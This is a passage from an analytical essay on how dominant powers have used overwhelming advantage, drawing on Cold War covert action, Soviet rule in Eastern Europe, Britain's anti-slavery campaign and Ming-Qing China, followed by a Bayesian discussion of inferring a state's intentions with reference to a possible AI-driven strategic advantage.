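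O'Rourke attributes nearly all of this to security, but the claim depends on a broad definition of the term. Few of the Latin American targets could have hurt the United States, and O'Rourke concedes that overthrowing them often seemed disproportionate to the military or economic interests at stake. O'Rourke's explanation is that Washington feared one defiant government would encourage others to defy it too. That fear is hard to distinguish from a wish to stay in charge, and it might persist even after a state was safe from attack.

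### Obedient governments and similar ones

A state that overthrows a government has to choose who replaces it, and the people who share the state's principles are often not the ones who will do as it asks.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, start from what the intervening state's leader needs to stay in office. Voters at home reward a president for foreign policies that bring them benefits, such as cheap oil or a useful military base. They gain much less from the quality of elections in a distant country. The foreign ruler must also please a "winning coalition", the political science term for the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy this group is large, so a leader who adopts an unpopular policy to please foreigners has to compensate millions of people, while a dictator may need to compensate only a few hundred.

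Suppose, for illustration, that an intervening state wants a policy that would cost every citizen of the target country the equivalent of $100. An elected president who depends on five million voters would need $500 million to compensate them. A general who depends on 500 officers could give each of them $100,000, a thousand times their loss, for $50 million. The intervening state could buy the general's obedience for a tenth of the price. For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs expect intervention to do little for democracy and often to set it back, even when the intervening state is a democracy.

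O'Rourke found that the United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of its 64 covert operations during the Cold War, and in at least six of those it was trying to replace a liberal democracy. It encouraged democracy in an eighth of the covert operations and half of the overt ones. American officials backed elections when they thought most of the population shared their aims. Otherwise they backed a group that did, along with whatever form of government would bring it to power.

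Owen's finding that states usually promote their own institutions seems to contradict this, but the two researchers counted different things. Owen looked for interventions aimed at a country's institutions, and his list omits the coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, where the United States mainly wanted a different policy. Even in Owen's cases, promoting similar institutions was partly a way to gain control, because a local party that shares the great power's ideology often depends on its help.

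According to O'Rourke, powerful states seldom attempt regime change unless two conditions hold. First, the dispute must look permanent, usually because the target government would risk losing power if it gave in. Second, there must be a plausible alternative leader who shares the intervener's goals. American officials often had trouble finding such a person. A state that could govern through machines, or keep a weak client in office with automated surveillance, would have less need to find one.

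### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it never gave the Soviet Union an ultimatum. Some people wanted it to, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. In 1946 the Truman administration proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would hand its bombs to an international authority once inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their monopoly in the meantime. The United States also cut its armed forces from about twelve million people to about one and a half million in two years, and it made no nuclear threat to stop communist governments from taking over most of Eastern Europe.

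Scruples played some part in the United States' decision not to attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly. NSC-68, an American planning paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also expressed doubt that an attack would work, and for most of the monopoly there had been good reason for doubt. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty two years later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy perhaps a third of Soviet industry, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

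The American nuclear monopoly was well short of a decisive strategic advantage. A government that avoids a war it might lose, or might win only with terrible losses, reveals little about what it would do if victory were easy. But the episode counts against the view that any state with a temporary lead will gamble everything to preserve it. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb, though many expected it to take longer, and they let the lead expire.

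The United States also acted covertly during its nuclear monopoly. O'Rourke dates its support for centre-right parties in France and Italy from 1947. In 1949, the last year of the monopoly, it began helping dissidents across Eastern Europe and secessionists inside the Soviet Union, including in Ukraine and the Baltic republics. These later operations failed completely and helped convince Stalin that cooperation with Washington was no longer possible. A leader who knew only that the United States had issued no ultimatum would have thought its intentions more restrained than they were.

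After the Second World War, the United States remade Germany and Japan. American staff in Tokyo drafted a new Japanese constitution in about a week in February 1946, and the occupation authorities broke up large estates and rewrote schoolbooks. The Allies acted first out of fear that Germany or Japan would start another war. The Americans promoted democracy because they believed it would make both countries more peaceful. They also compromised when it was convenient, keeping the emperor because he made Japan easier to govern and dropping some of their reforms once they wanted Japan as an ally against communism.

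The United States disliked both the Soviet and the Japanese systems, so its opinion of them explains little of why it treated Moscow and Tokyo differently. Japan had surrendered and American troops were already there, so imposing a new government took relatively little further effort. Both occupied countries also had experience of parliaments and parties, and their voters feared the neighbouring Soviet Union, which gave them a reason to side with the United States. Even so, O'Rourke records that the United States secretly supported centre-right candidates in Japanese elections from 1952 to at least 1968, to keep Japan obedient even though its institutions now resembled America's.

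### Soviet rule in Eastern Europe

In April 1945 Stalin told the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas that whoever occupies a territory also imposes his own social system on it, as far as his army can reach. By 1949 Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all had one-party governments modelled on the Soviet one, with secret police, censorship and a planned economy.

Fear of another invasion explains why Stalin wanted control of Eastern Europe. German armies had invaded Russia through it twice in thirty years, and the second invasion killed more than twenty million Soviet citizens. But fear does not fully explain why he wanted copies of the Soviet system there. Finland had fought beside Germany, yet it kept its parliament, private businesses and free elections. In return, it signed a treaty in 1948 promising to resist any German attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish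 territory, and it avoided offending Moscow. Soviet troops also left the Danish island of Bornholm in 1946 and eastern Austria in 1955, after Austria agreed to be neutral. Norman Naimark's *Stalin and the Fate of Europe* (2019) uses such cases to argue that Stalin had no fixed plan to make the whole continent communist.

Yugoslavia is the opposite case from Finland. Its communists had taken power mostly by their own efforts and eagerly imitated the Soviet system, but Tito refused to take orders from Stalin. In 1948 Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the Soviet bloc and tried to bring Tito down. Yet he tolerated Finland, a capitalist democracy that respected his wishes in foreign policy, which suggests that he cared more about obedience than about whether a state resembled the Soviet Union.

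Stalin did not settle for neighbours like Finland, probably because he doubted that freely elected governments in most of the region would stay obedient. In Hungary's fairly free election of November 1945, the communists won about 17 per cent of the vote. An elected Polish government would almost certainly have been hostile to Moscow. Communist rulers were reliable because they had little support at home and depended on the Red Army. Ideology also affected what Soviet leaders found threatening, since Leninists saw landowners and independent parties as natural allies of foreign capitalists. A less ideological Russian government with the same history of invasion might have worried about its neighbours' armies and foreign ministries and left their small businesses alone.

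The communist regimes in Eastern Europe lasted about forty years, longer than most of the client governments in O'Rourke's study, but Soviet troops repeatedly had to rescue them. They crushed revolts or reforms in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would not do so again, one government after another fell within months. Four decades of schools, newspapers and police had made people conform outwardly without much belief in the system.

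### Britain and the slave trade

After defeating Napoleon, Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world, and it used part of it to stop other countries from trading in slaves. Parliament had banned the trade for British subjects in 1807. Over the next sixty years the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people, while diplomats used bribes and threats to get foreign governments to sign treaties that allowed British officers to search their ships.

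Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that some 5,000 Britons died in it. Naval spending made up less than half of the cost, which also includes economic losses such as dearer sugar and lost trade. The estimate depends on guesses about what would have happened without the campaign, but even half of that figure would be an extraordinary amount for a country to spend on strangers.

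Kaufmann and Pape found no selfish motive large enough to explain the expense of Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. They credit religious Dissenters who thought slavery a national sin, and whose votes both parties needed in a closely divided Parliament. This is the best historical example of a state using its dominance out of conviction, though the conviction belonged to a well-organised minority. Most of the political class went along with it because refusing would have hurt them more at home.

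Britain tried to abolish the slave trade while mostly leaving governments alone. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and Brazil, which had ignored its own ban on the trade for two decades, began to enforce one. The Brazilian monarchy stayed as it was, and slavery itself continued there until 1888. Britain sometimes removed rulers who stood in the way. In 1851 it bombarded Lagos, drove out the king, Kosoko, and restored a rival, Akitoye, who promised to end the trade. Ten years later it annexed the town, by which time a campaign that began with conviction had become a convenient justification for expanding the empire.

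Britain also used force more readily against weak countries than strong ones when suppressing the slave trade. It sent warships against Portuguese and Brazilian slavers. But the United States refused to let British officers search ships under its flag, so slavers flew that flag for protection until Abraham Lincoln's government agreed to a treaty allowing searches in 1862. If Britain could have coerced the United States as easily as Portugal, its abolitionists would presumably have wanted it to. Few people today would blame them, which is a problem for any argument that a dominant power should never impose its values.

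### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with a larger lead over every other country than any state had held in modern times. According to Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. Those twenty-two years made up less than a tenth of the country's history but more than a quarter of its total time at war.

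Monteiro's explanation is that when only one superpower remains, weak countries lose the protection its rivals once gave them. A small state at odds with Washington can no longer turn to Moscow, so it has a strong incentive to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and Washington has a strong incentive to stop it. This leads to wars between the superpower and minor opponents, even if the great powers stay at peace. The same logic would apply after an AI race, at least until the winner was strong enough to disarm everyone else without a fight.

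Time at war is a crude measure of imposition, because the reasons for fighting varied. In 1991 the United States expelled Iraq from Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, although his army was in ruins. George H. W. Bush and his advisers did not want to occupy the country or break up their coalition. In 2003 his son, George W. Bush, invaded Iraq to remove Saddam. O'Rourke notes that every administration after the Cold War had embraced regime change somewhere, with targets that also included Haiti, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria. Democracy played a larger part in these efforts than before. With communism discredited, American leaders were more willing to believe that free voters would choose governments friendly to the United States, and George W. Bush expected Iraqis to do so. If he was right, the United States would not have to choose between an obedient government and a democratic one.

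The United States also showed restraint in these years, though this is easier to overlook. Russia was poor, badly governed and dependent on foreign loans during the 1990s. The United States gave it advice and expanded NATO towards its borders, but did not try to occupy it or dictate a constitution. It also did not try to overthrow the Chinese government after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Russia and China both had nuclear weapons, so it is impossible to say how much of this restraint was voluntary.

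In *After Victory* (2001), John Ikenberry argues that the winner of a great war can gain by limiting its own use of power, even if it has no retaliation to fear. It sets up institutions whose rules bind strong and weak states alike, and it gives weaker states a say in its decisions. Those states then have less reason to resist, so the winner has less need to coerce them, and the institutions may outlast its lead. The United States did this after 1945 with NATO and the economic institutions founded at Bretton Woods, and in the 1990s it enlarged NATO and helped create the World Trade Organization.

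Ikenberry describes self-binding as a bargain in which a dominant state limits its own power and weaker states consent to its leadership. Their consent is valuable when coercion is difficult and the leader expects to decline. A state whose AI made coercion easy and whose lead looked permanent would have less use for consent. Even the smaller American advantage strained the arrangement. The United States attacked Serbia in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 without authorization from the United Nations Security Council, and suffered no formal penalty.

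Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* traces the waves of domestic reform that followed each of the four great shifts of power in the twentieth century: the two world wars, the Depression and the Soviet collapse. The waves reached even countries that had little to do with the great powers. Coercion was one cause, but the rising power also offered rewards, and its success attracted imitators. Most of the countries that became democracies around 1991, for example, did so without an American invasion. The Depression worked against democracy, because fascist Germany seemed to have cured unemployment. A state that gained a decisive advantage from AI could expect a good deal of imitation, whatever its political system.

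### The Ming and Qing order

China was the strongest state in East Asia for most of the period from 1368, when the Ming dynasty took power, to the first Opium War with Britain around 1840. David Kang, in *East Asia Before the West* (2010), counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan in that time: a Ming invasion of Vietnam and a Japanese invasion of Korea. European states, meanwhile, fought one another constantly. Kang attributes the relative peace in East Asia to a shared Confucian culture and an accepted ranking of states. Neighbouring kings sent tribute and acknowledged the Chinese emperor as their superior, and in exchange they received recognition, trade and freedom to run their own affairs.

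The count depends on definitions. It leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, which came shortly before the Manchus conquered China and founded the Qing dynasty. A Qing army also marched into Vietnam in 1788 to restore a deposed ruler, and lost. More importantly, the count covers only the states that shared China's written culture. Peter Perdue's *China Marches West* (2005) describes the other frontier, where the Qianlong Emperor's armies destroyed the Zunghar state, the last great Mongol power in Central Asia, in the 1750s. Most of its people died of smallpox or were massacred, and the survivors scattered. The Qing took over what is now Xinjiang.

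Yuan-kang Wang's *Harmony and War* (2011) tests the cultural explanation by examining when the Song and Ming dynasties used force. Wang finds that they attacked when they were strong and turned to defence when they were weak, much as a realist would expect of any state. In the early Ming, for example, the Yongle Emperor personally led five campaigns against the Mongols. The fleet he sent across the Indian Ocean under Zheng He captured a Sri Lankan ruler, whom the court then replaced. Ming policy became far more cautious after the Mongols captured a later emperor in 1449. The Ming may have stopped the voyages more because of the cost of defending the north than out of restraint.

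Kang and the critics are partly describing different neighbours. The court generally wanted deference from settled kingdoms, but it wanted the nomads gone or under its control because they could threaten Beijing, and that fear explains much of the violence in the north-west. The court's concern for status explains the rituals in the east and why they were often enough to satisfy it. After his army's defeat in Vietnam, for example, the Qianlong Emperor recognised the victor as king once the victor had apologised and offered tribute.

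Neither the Ming nor the Qing made much effort to spread its institutions abroad, but both sometimes imposed them on peoples they brought under direct rule. Korea's kings submitted to the Qing in 1637 and continued to govern through their own officials, many of whom privately despised the Qing as barbarians. The Ming invaded Vietnam in 1406, supposedly to reverse a usurpation, and then made it a province, with Chinese schools, Chinese dress and a ban on some local customs. Rebels drove them out after twenty years. In the 1720s the Qing replaced many native chieftains in the south-west with appointed officials, though it later governed Xinjiang's Muslims largely through their own notables.

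### Limits of the historical record

Most of the two hundred cases are not independent. The same powers appear repeatedly, and they intervened in waves, often in response to one another. Only a handful of cases show what a dominant state does after its main rival has gone, and each had peculiarities that might explain the result. The leading power in all of them was also weaker than the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would be. The Truman administration faced the Red Army, Stalin faced American bombs, and the Qing lost a war in Vietnam.

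Counts of regime changes are hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to count the opportunities for them. Suppose great powers carried out 100 regime changes in 200 years. If there were five great powers and each could have overthrown any of fifty weaker governments every year, they had 50,000 opportunities and used 0.2 per cent of them. If only serious disputes count as opportunities, and there were 500 of those, they used 20 per cent. These numbers of opportunities are invented. Regime change looks extremely rare by the first measure but like an ordinary policy tool by the second, and a list of interventions can't show which measure is right.

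Researchers can find invasions much more easily than decisions not to invade. A cabinet that considers overthrowing a neighbour and drops the idea may leave only a memorandum, and one that never considers it leaves no record. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project on regime claims recorded some of the missing cases. John Tures collected explicit demands by one state for the removal of another's leader or political system, so researchers can study demands that did not end in force. The data are preliminary, cover only Latin American targets, and omit states that wanted a change of regime but did not say so.

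Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. O'Rourke could study the US government because Congress investigated it and archivists released its files. The Russian and Chinese governments have opened far less. The survey *Intervention and Regime Change* finds that research focuses heavily on the United States and other great powers, and has not isolated their motives. A count of known plots may therefore overstate how much the United States meddled relative to its rivals.

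The largest difference between these examples and the future case is the burden of conquest. Every conqueror needed soldiers and local collaborators, and most of those who stopped did so when the burden became too great. Covert action provides the best evidence of what happens when that burden falls. O'Rourke argues that secrecy could reduce the expected burden of an intervention so much that leaders went ahead with interventions they would otherwise have rejected. Norms against intervention did not stop them, because they could break the norms in private. American leaders chose covert intervention about ten times as often as overt intervention, knowing that it was more likely to fail, and they used it against allies and elected governments as well as enemies.

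## Inferring intentions from what a state does

Historians could study American covert action because officials eventually released the files. Anyone who wants to know what a present government would do with a decisive strategic advantage has no such files. They can count its missiles, watch how it treats small neighbours and read its speeches, but most of this evidence is compatible with several intentions, so they need a way to decide how much each observation should change their estimate.

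### How much an observation should count

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, provides one. Suppose every state belongs to one of two types. An aggressive state would impose its system on other societies if nobody could oppose it, and a restrained state would not. An observer starts with a probability for each type, called the prior, and then sees the state do something. The new probability that the state is aggressive is

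P(aggressive | act) = P(act | aggressive) × P(aggressive) ÷ [P(act | aggressive) × P(aggressive) + P(act | restrained) × P(restrained)]

Here P(act | aggressive) is the chance that an aggressive state would behave this way, and P(act | restrained) is the chance that a restrained one would. These chances are called likelihoods. If they are equal, even an act that looks generous does not change the estimate.

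An observer who has no idea whether a state is restrained or aggressive starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is aggressive. The state is weak and leaves its neighbours alone. A restrained state might do this 95 per cent of the time, since even restrained states sometimes fight over a border or out of fear. An aggressive state might do it 85 per cent of the time, because it would probably lose if it attacked. The probability that the state is aggressive therefore falls only to 0.425 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.47.

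Suppose a state has an advantage it could use and gives it up. If 40 per cent of restrained states and 10 per cent of aggressive ones would do that, the probability that the state is aggressive falls from 0.5 to 0.2. All these likelihoods are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| What the observer sees | Likelihood if aggressive | Likelihood if restrained | Probability of aggressive, starting from 0.5 |
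|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state shows restraint | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| A weak state attacks somebody | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| A strong state gives up a usable advantage | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A strong state keeps its advantage | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Reassuring evidence therefore tends to be either weak or rare. With these numbers, only a quarter of strong states would ever give up their advantage. An observer learns little when a strong state keeps its advantage, because most restrained states would do the same. An attack by a weak state is more informative than a period of peace, although the figure of 0.75 is too high if restrained states often attack out of fear.

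Two careful observers can still disagree about what the same act shows. Yarhi-Milo, in the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, cites Jervis's explanation that observers hold different theories about which behaviour goes with which kind of state. In Bayesian terms, they use different likelihoods, and they may also have different priors. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that a state was aggressive, and then saw it give up a usable advantage, should still be 69 per cent sure.

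### The patient revisionist

A weak but ambitious state has a good reason to behave well because it expects to be stronger later. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Adolf Hitler told German generals in private that he might use a rebuilt army to conquer living space in the East. He said the most dangerous time would be during the rebuilding, because France would attack first if it had real statesmen. In May he assured the Reichstag that Germany wanted peace, and the following January his government signed a ten-year non-aggression pact with Poland. A peaceful German government might have made the same speech and signed the same pact.

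Hitler was revisionist about territory, but a state that wants to change other countries' forms of government can wait in the same way. Many of these states fit Yarhi-Milo's category of opportunistic states, which would like a change in their favour and may have plans ready, but don't act while they expect to lose a lot by acting. Yoder's *The Uncertainty of Decline* describes the resulting conventional view that rising states have strong reasons to hide hostile aims while they are weak, so their cooperation is not credible evidence of peaceful aims.

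Even a long record of restraint would not settle whether a state is aggressive, because a single decision to wait could explain all the peaceful years. The years are therefore not separate pieces of evidence. If they were, and an aggressive state had a 0.85 chance of staying peaceful in a given year while a non-aggressive state had a 0.95 chance, thirty peaceful years would lower the probability that the state is aggressive from 0.5 to about 0.03.

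Suppose four in five aggressive states are patient and, while weak, keep the peace in 95 per cent of years, the same rate as restrained states. The remaining fifth are impulsive and keep it in only 45 per cent. On average, an aggressive state still has an 85 per cent chance of keeping the peace in the first year. After thirty peaceful years the observer can be almost certain that the state is not impulsive, but has learned nothing about whether it is patient or restrained. The probability that it is aggressive settles at 0.44, and more years of peace would not lower it.

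Waiting makes sense only for a state that expects to grow stronger. Leaders who think their state's power has peaked should act soon if they plan to act at all, so peaceful conduct is better evidence of restraint in a declining state than in a rising one. Leaders also have less reason to wait as they grow old, because few can be sure that their successors will carry out the plan.

A state's early conduct can mislead observers even when it isn't hiding anything. In 1895 the United States had the world's largest manufacturing economy and an army of fewer than 30,000 men, and probably nobody in Washington was planning to rule the Philippines. Four years later American soldiers were fighting Filipinos for control of the islands. Conduct can also change while goals stay the same. One of the letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if Beijing's goals have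 endured, its tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities.

Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models how a rival can learn more from a rising state's good conduct by pursuing limited containment that stops short of war. If seeming friendly is enough to make the rival stop competing, an aggressive state will pretend to be friendly. If the rival keeps some forces and alliances in place regardless, pretending brings a smaller reward and fewer aggressive states will do it. If containment reduced the chance that an aggressive state shows restraint from 0.85 to 0.60 and left restrained states at 0.95, seeing restraint would lower the probability of aggression to 0.39 instead of 0.47. However, containment might also frighten restrained states into behaving badly, and the rival would then learn much less from it.

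### Signals, indices and weapons

Jervis gave this subject much of its vocabulary in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Jack Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* that a signal, as Jervis uses the term, is a message that a state can send with little effort, such as a promise not to invade an island. An index is behaviour that is too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the state is, such as having no ships that could carry an army there. States can manipulate indices too, once they know that others rely on them. At a Moscow air show in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd several times, and American analysts overestimated the fleet.

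In a 1997 article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd suggested that security seekers and greedy states tend to differ in their ideology, their military policy, and how they treat minorities and weaker neighbours. If so, security seekers can often recognise one another and need not end up fighting by mistake.

Military policy is the most visible of these, and much of Jervis's later work concerns it. In a security dilemma, whatever one state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. Snyder reports Jervis's argument that the dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, especially if observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that wants only safety can then buy fortifications and short-range missiles, so a state that buys the means of conquest reveals that it wants more than safety.

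Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, doubts that observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, published in International Security, he notes that governments tried and failed to do so at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Great powers also have several missions, so even a restrained one will own many tanks and bombers. Deep arms cuts would be better evidence of restraint, but states seldom make them because they fear becoming vulnerable or seeming to lack resolve.

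Weapons are poor evidence that a state intends to impose its ideology, since it can destroy an enemy's army without wanting to change how the enemy's society is run. Preparations for governing are more informative. In 1942 the US Army opened a school at the University of Virginia to train officers to administer occupied countries, which it would have been very unlikely to do if the government had not been considering occupation. AI could make such preparations much harder to see. A data centre that designs medicines could be switched to running an occupation, and a state that planned to govern through machines would not need to train thousands of administrators.

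### Weak neighbours and subject peoples

How a state treats small, friendless neighbours roughly indicates how it would behave if it were unopposed everywhere. Fear of retaliation can explain why it is polite to a nuclear power, but not why it treats such a neighbour well. The stronger state's demands are the most useful evidence, as Stalin's treatment of Finland and Yugoslavia illustrates.

But other great powers are usually watching how a state treats its small neighbours and might offer them an alliance, so a revisionist state that is willing to wait has a reason to treat them well. Harsh treatment can also mislead, because it may come from a border claim or a fear of encirclement that would not apply to distant countries.

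Joseph (2026) argues in *The Origins of Great Power Rivalries* that states judge a rival's demands against their historical context to try to infer the principle behind them. Hitler's annexation of Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 was consistent with either a limited aim of uniting German speakers or an unlimited ambition. The two predicted different conduct only when he occupied Prague in March 1939, which was inconsistent with the limited aim.

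Minorities and conquered provinces are a closer parallel to a world without opposition, because no foreign army protects them from the government. How a government treats a group that has stopped resisting is evidence of whether it tolerates difference when it does not have to. In 1940 the Soviet Union took over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, held elections with a single list of candidates, and nationalised the banks and large businesses. Much the same happened in Poland and Hungary a few years later. But it did not happen in Finland, so a prediction about Finland based on the Baltic states would have been wrong.

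Governments often demand more conformity in places they regard as their own, where they fear secession or revolt, than they would abroad. But the reverse also happens, as when Victorian Britain extended the vote at home while ruling hundreds of millions of Indians who could not vote. The most relevant evidence would be how a state treats people it regards as foreign but controls completely, and most states today have few such people.

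### Documents, institutions and treaties

Public statements of peaceful intent are weak evidence, since peaceful and revisionist states would both make them. Public statements of ambition deserve more attention because a patient revisionist has a reason to avoid them. Hitler announced his plans to expand eastward in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s. But leaders also boast to please their followers, and Soviet leaders went on predicting the worldwide victory of communism long after most of them had stopped doing much to hasten it.

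Even finding the hostile passages in Chinese official texts takes skill. In one of the letters published with Doshi's, Ghiselli and Hall object to measuring Chinese attitudes by how often these texts mention the United States, because Beijing usually uses euphemisms to criticise the country.

Internal documents are better evidence than speeches because officials have to know the real plan to carry it out. They can still be misleading, because armed services routinely draw up plans for unlikely wars and departments exaggerate threats to win funding. In 1930, for example, American planners completed War Plan Red, which provided for a war with Britain and an invasion of Canada, though hardly anybody in Washington wanted such a war. The most relevant document would describe what a government intended to do once nobody could oppose it, but few governments are likely to have written one.

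A state's institutions are much harder to fake than its speeches. Kydd's 1997 article argued that democracies' intentions are especially easy to judge because they debate policy openly. Rosato replies that even in the United States, a handful of people keep plans for using force against major rivals secret, and that elected leaders can use their privileged information to get the policy they want. He adds that shared ideology does not prevent war, citing Germany's war against four other liberal great powers between 1914 and 1918. This example is weaker than it sounds because the German chancellor answered to the Kaiser, not to parliament.

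Individual domestic decisions may be more informative than a country's type of government. Goldfien and Joseph, in *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, show with a formal model that a choice at home can affect a state's reputation as much as a decision to fight, provided the leader cares enough about the domestic issue, because the leader then has too much at stake at home to choose merely to impress foreigners. Their model concerns resolve, meaning willingness to bear the costs of a fight, but similar reasoning can apply to aims.

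When Mikhail Gorbachev freed dissidents and let newspapers criticise the Communist Party, the effects inside the Soviet Union were enormous, but foreign governments could do little to exploit them. A frightened but restrained ruler could accept such reforms, whereas a ruler devoted to spreading the old system would have hated them. Domestic reforms are evidence of a ruler's intentions abroad only if views about domestic policy go together with views about other countries. Illiberal policies can also reassure foreign governments. In 1958 Gamal Abdel Nasser's arrests of Egyptian communists encouraged American officials to repair relations with him.

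Signing a treaty is weak evidence, because a state that intends to cheat will sign too. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Rosato thinks that joining security institutions reveals little, because bodies such as the League of Nations and the United Nations have neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against rule-breakers. He overstates the case against the UN, whose Charter does require members to refrain from force, but the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any penalty against themselves.

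Observers learn more when a treaty requires its members to give something up and lets others check that they have. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and let American inspectors watch. Compliance with a rule that nobody can enforce would be even better evidence, but outsiders would have trouble confirming it.

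### Whether intentions can be known

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues more generally that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, by which Rosato means its plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even knowing a state's goals would not be enough to infer its intentions, because a state that wants only security might plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or hegemony.

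Governments also cannot take each other's conduct at face value. Aggressive states try to look peaceful to lull their victims, and peaceful ones may try to look aggressive to deter attack. On this view, past actions are a good guide only if the same leader has the same goals and faces the same circumstances at home and abroad.

Kydd (2000) is more optimistic. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* uses game theory to show that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. For example, a state might withdraw troops from a border, leaving itself somewhat exposed. A security seeker may accept that risk because it values the lasting cooperation that could follow, while a greedy state gains less from cooperation and would rather keep its troops in place.

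Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. This is good evidence that people respond to costly gestures as the theory predicts. But the experimenters chose the players' rewards, and no experiment can establish how many real governments have the preferences the model requires.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied in *Correspondence* to Rosato's article. Haas and Owen, who also replied, had a particular stake in the debate because their own work treats ideology as an important reason governments see each other as threats.

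Some of the disagreement arises because Rosato sets a standard of confidence about a rival's intentions that governments seldom need to meet before they act. Suppose a state loses 30 units by preparing for an aggressive rival, and 100 if it is unprepared and the rival is aggressive. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of aggression is above 0.3, so evidence that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the right decision, even though a one-in-five chance of aggression remains. In the early 1900s Britain withdrew much of its navy from American waters because it needed the ships elsewhere. It could not be sure of American goodwill, but it judged a war with the United States unlikely enough to take the risk.

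Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, argues that in several supposed cases of mutual trust, including that Anglo-American rapprochement, the two sides in fact mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. Both descriptions can be true. But by the sum above, Rosato's pessimism is most justified when an unprepared country would lose its independence for good. If that loss counts as 1,000 on the same scale, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 0.03. Hardly any realistic evidence would bring a suspicious government's estimate down that far.

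*Against Optimism*, Rosato's chapter on the opposing arguments, also discusses the idea that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one. They can if they are independent. Four such clues, each twice as likely to come from a restrained state as from an aggressive one, would lower the probability of aggression from 0.5 to about 0.06. But a rising state's modest arsenal, polite diplomacy and good treaty record may all result from its weakness, in which case they count as little more than one clue.

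Mastro argues, against the sceptics, that a state's current intentions are largely knowable and its future ones less so. The war in Ukraine offers good support for the claim about current intentions, since American officials warned publicly for weeks that Russia was preparing to invade before it did so in February 2022. Rosato is mostly concerned with longer periods, on which the two scholars are closer than they seem, because Rosato also considers future intentions harder to know. Intentions may change when new leaders take power, or when existing leaders reconsider because technology or the balance of power has changed. Mastro does see one way to anticipate future intentions, which Stanford FSI reports is that they depend largely on how the state's pursuit of its current ones turns out.

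### Which arguments survive overwhelming power

Predicting what a state would do with a decisive strategic advantage means predicting its future intentions in circumstances its leaders have never experienced. Rosato's warning that states revise their plans when power shifts applies especially here, because no shift would be larger. Mastro's confidence about current intentions still holds but is less useful, because an observer could know all of a government's current plans and still not know what it would decide on discovering that nobody could stop it.

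Kydd's argument depends on friendly gestures being risky, but a dominant state risks very little by making them. Suppose a state needs 100 drones to subdue any rival and owns 1,000. It can scrap 800 in front of inspectors and still have enough, so an aggressive state would do it as readily as a restrained one. Only cuts below 100 would distinguish the two, provided the state could not quickly build more. Gestures that would reassure a rival of equal strength are therefore not credible evidence of restraint when a dominant state makes them.

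A decisive advantage also weakens the incentive to deceive. A patient revisionist state hides its aims to avoid opposition, and can state them openly once opposition is hopeless. Its statements and conduct would then be excellent evidence of its intentions, but would come too late for other states to act on.

Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and almost always compete because of it. A state with a secure advantage would have escaped that dilemma. Its behaviour while competing would therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour after winning, because any ruthlessness may have come from fear it no longer has, and any politeness from caution it no longer needs.

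The most reliable evidence of a state's intentions comes from behavior that foreign rivals did not influence. This includes how a government treats people already in its power and what reforms it makes at home when no foreigner can reward or punish it. These conditions are somewhat like those a decisive advantage would create everywhere. Both kinds of evidence are imperfect, because rulers may treat foreigners differently from their subjects, and a government that has never ruled foreigners has no record of how it treats them when it does.

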